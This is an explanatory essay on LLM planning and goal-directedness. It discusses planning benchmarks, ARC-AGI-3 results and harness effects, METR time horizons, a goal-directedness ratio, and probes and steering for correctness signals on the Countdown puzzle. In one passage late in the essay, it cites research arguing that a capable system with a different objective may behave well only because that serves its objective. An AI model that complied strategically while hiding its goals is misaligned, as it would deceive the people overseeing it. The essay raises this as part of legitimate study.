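Scorpion Maidu and DecStar had each won a track of the 2023 competition. The reasoning models differed widely in how much they depended on names. When the names were disguised, DeepSeek R1 solved 41 percent fewer tasks, GPT-5 solved 26 percent fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6 percent fewer. Overall strength doesn't fully explain the difference, since the older Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 161 tasks with normal names but just 12 percent fewer with disguised ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro compensated for the lack of meaningful names with much longer chains of thought, which sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

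Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks is uneven. In the table below, "recognized" marks domains that the model regularly identified in its chain of thought from their structure, despite the random strings.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, random strings | Scorpion Maidu | Recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34 | 31 | 29 | Yes |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 44 | 40 | 23 | No |
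| Floortile (painting a floor) | 25 | 18 | 21 | Yes |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 36 | 35 | 45 | No |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 16 | 15 | 31 | No |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 15 | 14 | 22 | Yes |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 45 | 44 | 30 | No |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 30 | 34 | 33 | Yes |

Gemini solved 36 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu in Childsnack and Spanner, where the same few actions repeat many times, but 25 fewer across the other six domains. Its weakest results by comparison were in Rovers, Miconic and Sokoban. A different choice of domains could easily reverse the ranking. Picking the best of the three planners for each domain would also give 253 solved tasks, more than Gemini's 245, but those picks could only be made with hindsight.

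With the domains disguised, Gemini solved a net seven fewer tasks in the four domains it recognized and seven fewer in the four it did not. If it had relied on recognizing a domain and recalling how to solve it, the loss should have been larger in the unrecognized domains. The equal losses are good evidence against recall of the domain as the main explanation, although a model can use a familiar kind of strategy without being able to name the puzzle.

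Language models need far more computing resources than the planners. The planners run on a single processor core and typically solve a task within seconds. DeepSeek R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics-card memory just to run, and according to Corrêa and colleagues, language models use orders of magnitude more energy than the planners. For someone who has a formal description of a task and wants a plan, a planner is still the better choice. In the dispute about whether transformers can reason toward goals, this difference in resources matters less than the fact that the models solved the tasks without a planner.

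Several of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found one of 1,729 steps in Miconic. VAL rejects a plan if even one action is impossible, so this is the strict case of LeCun's formula, in which every step has to be right. At an error rate of 0.1 percent per step, a 1,729-step plan would succeed only 18 percent of the time. One success doesn't establish the error rate, but several models produced valid plans of several hundred steps, which suggests that errors in the final answer can be very rare once a model has worked out the plan in its chain of thought.

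### Shortest plans, graphs and interleaved goals

A valid plan may be needlessly long, so Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared Gemini 3 Pro's plans with the shortest possible ones. They made Blocksworld tasks harder by adding towers, making them taller, or increasing everything at once. The prompt contained the rules and one solved example.

They also rewrote the tasks as operations on a graph. The table became a root node, each tower became a branch, and the hand became a "transfer node" that holds one item. This graph has the same shape as the path-star graph, on which small transformers failed to learn the first step, but Gemini can trace the branches in its chain of thought before it chooses a first step.

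| Tasks | Blocks: valid plans | Of these, shortest | Graph: valid plans | Of these, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More towers, one goal block in each (43 tasks) | 14 | 9 | 13 | 5 |
| Taller towers, one goal block in all (48) | 13 | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Everything increased together (33) | 16 | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| Two interleaved goal blocks per tower (50) | 18 | 5 | – | – |

The model failed on most of the tasks, many of which were very large, but the plans that worked were often the shortest possible. One working plan had 619 steps. The main text's claim that successful plans are always the shortest possible is too strong, since one valid plan took 456 steps when 268 would have been enough.

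The graph version gave similar totals, so Gemini doesn't depend on words like "block" and "table". However, the graph version disguises the problem less than random strings do, because the prompt explained the rules with ordinary terms such as "parent", "leaf" and "detach".

In the interleaved tasks, each tower contained two goal blocks, and the goal made the model alternate between towers, so emptying one tower after another no longer gave the shortest plan. Gemini found a shortest plan for 10 percent of all tasks, down from 21 percent, and its other valid plans were typically 25 to 35 percent too long. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that the model had learned an efficient strategy for separate towers and fell back on a less efficient one when the goals interacted. They report in their main text that about 58 percent of plans were valid in each setting, but the counts in their appendix,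 shown above, come to 33 and 36 percent. By either set of figures, interleaving made plans longer but did not make failure more common.

Gemini's successful runs used about 47 tokens of reasoning per step of the shortest plan. Summaries of its reasoning show it starting from a goal block and finding the block on top of it, then the block on top of that, until it has listed every block to remove. Bohnet and colleagues take this as evidence that the model simulates an algorithm step by step. They also consider whether it stores the towers as a kind of internal map, but they could not test this without access to its activations.

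Their comparison with classical planners is much less informative. They gave the planners only 60 seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Corrêa and colleagues' test, and LAMA solved few of the tasks in that time. A short program that cleared each goal block and stacked it would immediately find the shortest plan for every task in the first three rows. The planners lacked that strategy because they are built to handle any domain.

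### The questions a planner has to answer

Models' results on complete plans contrast with their results on the separate questions a planner answers while making a plan. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,040 such questions, covering eight tasks in 13 domains. It tested 15 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o, o1-preview, DeepSeek R1 and GPT OSS 120B, but did not test GPT-5 or any version of Gemini.

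| Question | GPT-4o | o1-preview | GPT OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will this action change? | 78% | 89% | 79% |
| Which action brings the goal closer? | 55% | 80% | 78% |
| Which fact must become true on the way to the goal? | 29% | 56% | 49% |
| Which actions are possible now? | 25% | 44% | 0% |
| Which action can never become possible? | 1% | 12% | 13% |

Kokel and colleagues read the scores harshly when they conclude that the models lack even the most basic ability to identify which actions are possible. A model asked to list the possible actions earned a point only if it listed all of them and no others. With partial credit, o1-preview would have scored 57 percent. The researchers also limited answers to 1,000 tokens, or 4,000 for the GPT OSS models, which may have cut off some reasoning. When a model that usually picks a good next action scores 0 percent, the test conditions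 seem a more likely cause than a lack of the skill. When o1-preview failed to find the first impossible action in a plan, its answer was off by one place in 86 percent of cases, so some of those failures may be miscounts.

Even so, the models scored better on choosing the next action than on listing all the possible ones, as one would expect if they plan more by strategy than by exhaustive search. A classical planner considers every possible action in a state because any of them might lead to the goal, but someone following a strategy needs only one good action. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) gave the same 1,040 questions to 11 small open models, most of them newer, and argues that the answers reflect two distinct planning abilities.

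### What a known strategy could explain

Many planning domains have a general strategy that solves every task. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) uses Spanner as its example and notes that language models can write such strategies as Python programs with loops. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 Spanner tasks. In Blocksworld, its chain of thought often followed the cruder strategy from the start of this section, putting every block on the table and then building the goal. Bohnet and colleagues' formula is derived from a strategy, so a model could reach the optimum on separate towers without searching for the shortest plan.

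This explanation only partly fits the domains where the models did badly. Sokoban has no simple recipe, because a box pushed into a corner is stuck there, and Gemini solved only a third of those tasks. But Gemini also failed on nine Miconic tasks that every planner solved, even though a lift can always fetch passengers one at a time and take them to their floors. Miconic tasks have up to 470 passengers, so the more likely problem there is keeping track of a very long plan.

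A model that knows a general strategy still has to do some reasoning. The tasks were new, so it could not have memorized their plans. To apply "clear the goal blocks, then stack them", it has to find those blocks, work out what is on top of them and put the actions in a workable order. A different goal calls for different actions from the same starting position. This meets the first requirement of goal-directed reasoning, which is choosing steps because they lead to a specified outcome. Sutton's exception for mathematics should extend to planning tasks, since their rules are also known.

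DeepSeek R1, a transformer that writes one token at a time, solved 157 of Corrêa and colleagues' tasks without tools, so neither the architecture nor autoregressive generation prevents planning on this scale. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the jump from 20 tasks solved by GPT-4.1 to 205 by GPT-5 mainly to training for reasoning.

The second requirement, changing steps when they stop leading to the outcome, is harder to assess from these tests because the model submits a finished plan and nothing unexpected happens while a validator carries it out. Gemini's longer plans for interleaved goals still reached the goal, and the prompt asked for a correct plan, not the shortest one, so they don't show that the model kept to a habit it should have changed. Tasks with no solution are a better test, because the right response is to abandon the strategy. On these, o1-preview usually carried on anyway,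 and neither Corrêa and colleagues nor Bohnet and colleagues report giving such tasks to the newer models.

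## ARC-AGI-3 and long software tasks: finding a goal and keeping to it

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a collection of small turn-based games. The player starts without the rules and goal that a Blocksworld prompt provides, and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, introduced the first puzzles in the series in 2019 to test how well a system handles tasks it has never seen.

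Each turn, the player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until it acts. The games contain no words or numbers, and the designers avoid conventions such as green for "go". In the game cd82, one key rotates a container and another pours paint. The player wins by lining up the container and dipping it so that the paint reproduces a small picture in the top left corner, but it has to work out for itself that the picture is a target.

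According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report, the official prompt for language models begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." This gives the model a goal, but the model can't pursue it until it works out what winning means in that game. The designers chose what counts as winning, so the games can test whether a model infers a goal from evidence, but they can't settle Sutton's claim that language models have no goals of their own.

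### Scoring and the first results

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed it the first time they saw it. This is what the foundation means when it says humans can solve 100 percent of the games, so a typical person might still fail some of them.

The score for a level depends on a, the number of actions the model took, and h, roughly the median number for the people who completed that level:

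S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Later levels count for more. In a five-level game the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and an unfinished level scores zero. Suppose a model takes as many actions as people do on level 1, takes twice as many on levels 2 and 3, and never finishes level 4. It scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25)/15, or 15 percent, although it completed three of the five levels. To save money, the testers stop a run once the model has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

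On the 55 private games used to test commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50 percent at launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40 percent, GPT-5.4 0.20 percent and Grok 4.20 0.10 percent. If each game had five levels, a model would score 0.5 percent by matching people on the first level of one game in 13 and finishing no other levels.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved more of Corrêa and colleagues' planning tasks than the best classical planner, so planning was probably not its main obstacle on ARC-AGI-3. Later evidence suggests that the model had trouble working out the rules and the goal, and that the test setup also hindered it.

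### Three kinds of error

In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 runs by two models from spring 2026, including the models' written reasoning. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the main patterns.

Most often, a model noticed what individual actions did but didn't combine these observations into a theory of the game. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had written by its fourth step that one key rotates the container, and by its sixth that another pours paint. It never concluded that it should line up the container and reproduce the picture.

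The models also mistook new games for ones they already knew. GPT-5.5 took ls20, a game about combining keys, for the arcade game Breakout, with bricks at the top and a paddle below. In other runs, models took the game for Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban. This resembles the retrieval that Kambhampati suspected in planning, but here the familiar pattern led the model to the wrong goal instead of helping it.

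The third error was to treat a win as proof of the theory behind it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the theory that a click teleports the active character. The game is about pushing and matching shapes, but the first level was simple enough to win anyway. On the second level, the model kept clicking on targets and never recovered. It clearly failed the second requirement for goal-directed reasoning, which is to change steps when they stop leading to the outcome.

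The two models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a false rule and keep it. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities and sometimes found the right rule, but then moved on to other theories instead of acting on it. This happened in ar25, a game of mirrored movement.

### What the adapted setup adds

A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model receives at each turn and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward the notes that a model writes in its visible replies. OpenAI's models do most of their reasoning in a hidden chain of thought, which the standard harness discarded after every action, as The Decoder reported in July.

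OpenAI then ran GPT-5.6 Sol with two features of its own programming interface. One keeps the hidden reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarizes old context instead of deleting it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that with both features on, the model solved all six levels of cd82, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. So at least for OpenAI's models, the failure to combine observations came partly from software that discarded the model's reasoning about them.

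ARC Prize now reports results both with the standard harness and with a "provider adapter" that uses each company's own features for managing context.

| Model (2026) | Standard | Adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
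| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The standard score for Fable 5.2 comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, an account of the foundation's December results. The 97.7 percent figure comes from ARC Prize's results page. It is presumably an adapted score, since the page's figures for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon are adapted scores.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2 percent on the standard harness and 96.7 percent with the adapter. There should be little hidden reasoning to preserve at that setting, so most of the gain probably came from keeping the history of the game. On the standard harness, Astra scored lower with low reasoning effort (17.5 percent) than with none, possibly because a model without hidden reasoning does more of its thinking in its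 visible reply, which the harness keeps.

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a model had figured out how a game works, it usually played about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even after they learned to win.

Other harnesses add more than memory. Researchers at Duke University built one that lets the model search its own history with Python code. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another, and the ARC Prize Foundation concluded that hand-built strategies don't carry over to new games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions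 against what happened, and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 95.4 percent. Those games are easier than the private ones, and the researchers reran any game that scored below 80 once and kept the better result. Even so, writing such a program gives the model something close to a verifier, because it can check each prediction against the next screen, although the game doesn't reveal the goal in advance.

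TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the 99.9 percent score came from a model plus a harness, while the product on sale is a model. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness so that every company's model is treated alike, and because it thinks a generally intelligent system should manage with its own notes. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) goes further and counts a changed game description as a different environment.

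The adapted result is the fairer test of what the network can do. The adapter preserves what the model has already seen and produced, and contains no strategy for the games, search program or verifier. A transformer uses written reasoning to get past the limits of a single forward pass, so deleting that reasoning after each move removes part of its computation. The people in the foundation's tests could remember their thoughts between moves. The 37 points that Astra lost on the standard harness are therefore weak evidence of how well it can infer a goal.

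Memory can't explain the whole rise, though. The same two settings only tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, and scores on the standard harness rose from 0.5 to about 80 percent in eight months. Those gains must come mainly from the models. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, including reflection equations that the model wrote for itself. Astra's notes used a similar shorthand, in which "extend8 to3" is one step of a plan. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, welcomed this as a symbolic model of the world, but added in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that nobody knows how robust the ability is.

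Practice on similar games may account for some of the improvement. ARC Prize suspects this happened with its earlier puzzles, because Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned it. ARC Prize deliberately made the private ARC-AGI-3 games different from the public ones, so models are unlikely to have improved by recalling particular games. A model could still have learned from other games what goals designers tend to choose. ARC Prize also notes that its games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world.

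### Separating ability from its use

A model that knows its goal may still not do all it can to reach it. Everitt and colleagues proposed a ratio that places a model's score between the score from random choices and the best score its abilities allow. The ratio is hard to calculate because that best score has to be estimated.

In their tower task, the model has to stack the two tallest blocks, but each measurement of a block has a typical error of 10 percent. The researchers first had the model estimate one block's height as a separate task and recorded its errors. They then simulated thousands of tower tasks, adding errors drawn from that record to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of those simulated towers is the height the model could achieve if it measured as carefully as it had in the separate task.

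For example, suppose the blocks are 6, 7 and 10 cm tall. The best tower is 17 cm and a random pair averages 15.33 cm. A model that measures each block once picks the right pair about 86 percent of the time, for an average of about 16.86 cm. If its record shows that it can reliably tell 6 cm from 7 cm, it could have averaged 17 cm, and its goal-directedness is

(16.86 − 15.33) / (17 − 15.33) = 0.92

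If its record shows that 16.86 cm is the best it could manage, the same result earns a score of 1.

Three other tasks followed the same method, each with three to five blocks:

- In the cognitive effort task, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible. The subtasks measured how many arrangements it could think of and how well it evaluated and compared them.
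- In the plan-and-execute task, it also had to build the towers, while the program replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted a passage from Wikipedia as a distraction.
- The combined task withheld the heights as well, so the model had to measure, plan and build.

Several models scored close to 1 on cognitive effort. On plan-and-execute, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet built imperfect towers but still had very high goal-directedness, because they handled disruptions as well within the larger task as they did when building was their only job. This is evidence that they can change course, which the one-shot planning tests couldn't show. GPT-4o was nearly perfect when building was its only job but did no better than the others on the whole task, so its goal-directedness score was lower.

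The main weakness was measuring too few times. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then took only one measurement of each and built a poor tower. Longer context didn't explain the decline. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement didn't close the gap.

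Everitt and colleagues interpret the scores as evidence of a lasting trait, because the models ranked in much the same order on all four tasks. But a model could also score low because it is pursuing a different goal from the one in the prompt. Developers often train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which may lead a model to stop measuring early. The method also assumes that a small task demands less motivation than a large one.

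Later work has also looked inside the model. Arghal and colleagues, who ran the maze experiments with the useless key, argue that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of a system's goals as its abilities grow, because a system with a different objective may comply when doing so serves that objective. OpenAI says that, in ordinary use, its models before GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated a user's correction as a new goal and lost track of the original request, and that Astra does this less.

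### Software tasks that take people hours

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures performance on long tasks by a model's time horizon. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, has the model attempt the same tasks, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode with METR's David Rein, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose time horizon was 4 hours and 50 minutes. That is how long the task takes a person, and the model may finish much sooner.

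The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In its February progress report, METR (2026) explained that it was running short of hard tasks because most of the tasks used for its original estimates had taken people eight hours or less. Opus 4.5 is also older than every model in the ARC-AGI-3 table, so its time horizon probably understates what the newest models can do.

Most employers would want a success rate well above 50 percent. If the failure rate per hour of human work were constant, as in LeCun's formula, Opus 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half, and 99 percent of the time only on tasks that take them about four minutes. The real rate may not be constant, since a model can recover from a mistake after seeing a failed test or an error message.

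To complete a task that takes a person nearly five hours, a model usually has to keep to one goal through many intermediate steps. Success is therefore strong evidence that generating text one token at a time doesn't rule out pursuing a goal over a long task. Failure is harder to interpret, because a time horizon doesn't distinguish a model that couldn't find a bug from one that stopped looking too early. To tell them apart, METR would need to test the model separately on the parts of each task, as Everitt and colleagues did with their blocks.

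## The Countdown puzzle: signals of correctness inside the model

When a model gives up on a software task too early, it is rarely clear from its output whether it misjudged its progress or never judged it at all. Several groups have looked for such judgements in the network's activations using Countdown, a number puzzle from a television quiz show. The player adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides given numbers to reach a target, using each number no more than once. For example, if the numbers are 2, 3 and 7 and the target is 13, a solution is 2 × 3 + 7.

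| Step | Numbers left | Can they still make 13? |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2, 3, 7 | Yes |
| 3 + 7 = 10 | 2, 10 | No |
| Go back to the start | 2, 3, 7 | Yes |
| 2 × 3 = 6 | 6, 7 | Yes |
| 6 + 7 = 13 | 13 | Target reached |

After 3 + 7 = 10, the remaining numbers can make only 12, 8, 20 or 5, so the player has to go back. A program can check any finished answer, and by trying every continuation it can also tell whether an unfinished attempt can still reach the target. With four numbers there are 1,152 paths to try, according to *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025). Each move applies one of four operations to a pair of numbers, and there are six possible pairs for the first move, three for the second and one for the last, which gives 24 × 12 × 4.

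Some versions require the player to use every number, so a move that reaches the target can still be a dead end. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives the example of making 10 from 2, 3 and 5. The obvious move, 2 × 5 = 10, leaves the 3 unused. The solution is 2 + 3 = 5, then 5 + 5 = 10.

### Reading a signal and showing that the model uses it

A linear probe takes the activations at one point in the network, a vector h, and turns a weighted sum of them into a probability:

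p = σ(w · h + b)

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on examples labelled right or wrong, without changing the language model, then test the probe on new examples.

The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

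A high AUROC shows that the activations contain information about correctness, but not that the model uses it. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare this to forecasting share prices with the help of an uncle who is always wrong. Reversing his tips gives good forecasts, but the reversed tips aren't his beliefs, because he buys shares according to the original ones. Levinstein and Herrmann adopt Harding's three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property: the pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong.

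Testing for use means changing the activations and watching what the model does. Researchers can switch off part of the network, or they can steer it by adding a direction v with strength β:

h′ = h + βv

If v is the weight vector of a correctness probe and β is positive, the probe will assign the new state a higher probability of being correct. The model's answers may or may not change as well.

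### How a small model compares its result with the target

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train the small model Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown. The trained model wrote its attempts in a fixed pattern. Given 20, 14 and 40 and the target 28, it tried 40 − 14 − 20 and wrote "(not 28)". After three more failures, it tried 40 × 14 / 20 = 28 and wrote "(this works)". Because the pattern was fixed, the researchers knew where each verdict would appear and could examine the activations just before it. A probe on those activations distinguished the two verdicts with more than 90 percent accuracy in most layers.

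The target is in the prompt, so a transformer could check an attempt by attending back to it. Lee and colleagues looked for heads that put at least 10 percent of their attention on the target when the model had just found a solution. They found 33 among the model's 576 heads (25 according to an appendix), nearly all in the first 22 of its 36 layers. Feed-forward vectors in the later layers raise the probability of words such as "success" and "correctly". The researchers propose that the heads bring in the target for comparison, a match activates these vectors, and the model then writes "this works".

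The researchers tested this account on 300 puzzles that the model had solved, switching off the 33 heads whenever it was about to give a verdict. The model then rejected nearly all its correct solutions and kept searching. Switching off three heads in the same layer was enough to cause this, and it reduced the activity of most of the feed-forward vectors to near zero or below. Switching off the "success" vectors alone made the model less certain, but its most likely next word was still "this". Other selection methods found sets of 8 to 17 heads that also disabled the check when switched off, so the three are probably only part of the mechanism.

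This is good evidence that the model uses these signals, but the check is narrow. In one of the paper's examples, the model has to make 46 from 3, 87 and 38. It writes 87 − 38 − 3, which is correct, but miscalculates the result as 113 and rejects it. The comparison was right, since 113 is not 46, but it didn't test the arithmetic that produced 113. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a similar check would be of little use in a task whose prompt doesn't contain the answer to compare with.

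The mechanism didn't depend entirely on reinforcement learning. When the researchers gave the original Qwen2.5-3B five worked examples in the prompt, it solved puzzles in the same format, and switching off heads that attended to the target again disrupted its verdicts. Switching off the three heads alone had less effect, which led Lee and colleagues to suggest that reinforcement learning had strengthened an existing mechanism. In *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), by contrast, some heads that were negligible in the base model became critical to its reasoning after training on mathematics. The finding about the original Qwen model still counts against Shanahan's claim that the mechanisms of a bare text predictor cannot be sensitive to truth, at least for the simple question of whether two numbers match.

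A larger general reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, was harder to disrupt. With hundreds of heads switched off, it often marked a correct solution as wrong but then wrote "Wait" and corrected itself. It probably has other ways to check a result.

### Predicting whether an intermediate answer is right

Most reasoning problems don't include the answer in the prompt, so a model has less to compare its result with. Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that developers can train language models to predict whether they know the answer to a question. Later researchers looked for signs of correctness in models' activations, including before the models had finished reasoning.

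Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, studied six open-weight reasoning models on mathematics and logic problems. They split each chain of thought where the model seemed to start a new approach, often with words like "wait" or "alternatively". Another language model extracted the answer from each piece and compared it with the correct one. They then used a probe to predict whether each answer was correct from the last layer's activations at the end of the piece. In many cases a linear probe was sufficient.

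They also measured calibration, or how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a probe gives many answers a probability of 80 percent, about 80 percent of them should be right. The expected calibration error groups answers with similar scores and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_k / N) · |share right in group k − average score in group k|

where n_k is the number of answers in group k and N is the total. Calibration and ranking are different skills. If 77 percent of answers are right, a probe that gives every answer 0.77 has no calibration error, but its AUROC is only 0.5.

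The table shows how a probe trained on MATH, a set of competition problems, performed elsewhere. The model is R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

| Tested on | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| AIME (harder competition problems) | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| KnowLogic (logic puzzles) | 0.63 | 0.08 |

The probe still ranked answers fairly well on AIME, but its probabilities were off by 28 percentage points on average. In the training data, 77 percent of this model's intermediate answers on MATH were right, compared with 35 percent on AIME, so a probe fitted to MATH probably overestimated the chance that an AIME answer was right. When Zhang and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the same kind of problem, the calibration error ranged from 1 to 14 percentage points across models and datasets. They describe it as below 10 points, which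 is true of most but not all of their results.

They then used the probe to stop the model early. When an intermediate answer's score passed a threshold, a program accepted that answer and cut off the rest of the reasoning.

| Rule on MATH | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Let the model finish | 88.6% | – |
| Stop at a score of 0.90 | 88.6% | 19% |
| Stop at a score of 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |

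Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers reached 82.5 percent, compared with 87.4 percent for the probe with a threshold of 0.8, which used about the same number of tokens. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models encode a notion of correctness but fail to exploit it. The savings show that the models often continue after reaching an answer that the probe can identify as right. But an outside program did the stopping, so the experiment can't show how much the model uses the signal in its own reasoning, or whether it would act on the signal if asked to review its answer.

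A model can also state its confidence in words, and this stated confidence may be well or poorly calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 leading models 200 questions and scored them by the squared difference between stated confidence and outcome. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several scored worse than random guessing with confidence set to the chance of being right. Two scored better than the human tester. More reasoning effort generally helped, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

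### Correctness or something that goes with it

A probe may learn a property that merely accompanies correctness in its training examples. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to recognize true statements from the activations of LLaMA 30B, an early open-weight model. A probe on the last layer classified 83 percent of scientific statements correctly, but only 41 percent of negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", worse than guessing. It apparently treated many negated sentences much like the originals. Adding the original sentences and some other negations to the training data raised its accuracy on negated statements only to 53 percent. A probe might also detect whether people commonly believe a statement, or whether it reads like an encyclopedia entry. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) argues that probes meant to distinguish kinds of reasoning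 had detected the format of the task.

For reasoning problems, the most obvious confounder is difficulty. A probe could do well by recognizing hard questions without detecting how the model is handling them. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, controlled for this by comparing right and wrong attempts at the same question, so difficulty could not explain a difference in their scores. The model, Ouro-RLTT, passes each token through the same layers four times, and the questions were small logic problems. The probe read only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated any answer, and scored the right attempt higher in 74 percent of pairs. There were only 73 pairs, and a similar test on GSM8K was inconclusive.

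Kirin also found that a separate language model could predict correctness about as well from the text of those 48 tokens. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, report a similar result for two Qwen3 models on hard mathematics. Their probe reached an AUROC of 0.81, while a classifier given only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.77 to 0.78. The difference was smaller than the 0.05 they had set in advance as the threshold for evidence that the probe was using something beyond the text. These results weaken the idea that the activations contain much information about correctness that isn't already in the text. The network may still have its own signal of correctness, since it also processes the text it generates.

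Knowing where an answer went wrong is also more useful than knowing that it is likely to be wrong. Subhnil and colleagues restarted the models from different points in failed solutions to find the step after which almost no continuation succeeded. For the larger model, the probe rated 81 percent of the solutions ruined by such a step as at least 50 percent likely to succeed. No single probe located the step better than a rule based only on the length of the solution.

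Levinstein and Herrmann leave open the possibility that language models have beliefs, despite the failures of probes. They also reject the argument that a system trained only to predict tokens cannot track truth, because tracking truth may be a good way to predict tokens.

### Trying to steer a model toward the right answer

Countdown lets researchers label every step of an attempt, not just the outcome. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) built a version called ChainSearch, which gives the player six numbers and a target between 100 and 999. They trained a four-layer transformer with 3 million parameters from scratch on written searches that include an explicit instruction to go back. No target appeared in both the training and test data. The model solved 71 percent of new puzzles, which left enough failures to study.

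The researchers used two labels. The first records whether the target is still reachable from the current numbers without going back. In the puzzle with 2, 3 and 7, it changes to "no" after 3 + 7 = 10 and returns to "yes" when the player goes back. The second records whether the final answer is correct, so it is "yes" throughout that attempt, including at the dead end.

The first label is wrong in one of the paper's illustrations, which marks 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450 as a dead end for the target 425, although 450 − 50 / (3 − 10 / 10) = 425. If the labelling program made similar mistakes, some reachability labels would be wrong too, but the final-answer labels would be unaffected.

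Probes for the final answer were better than chance early in the search, and their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end. Part of the late rise occurs because the model has by then written out most or all of its solution. Kirin found the same problem in an earlier test, where 56 percent of the answers stated the correct conclusion in the text that the probe read.

Nwadike and colleagues then tried to use the signal to improve the model's reasoning. They obtained steering directions in three ways: from the weights of a probe, from the difference between average activations in right and wrong attempts, and by optimizing a vector to make correct final answers more likely. The table shows results from three of the attention-head tests, each run on 256 puzzles.

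| Steering direction | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 5 | 4 |
| Direct optimization | 5 | 3 |
| Probe weights, all 22 heads | 3 | 7 |

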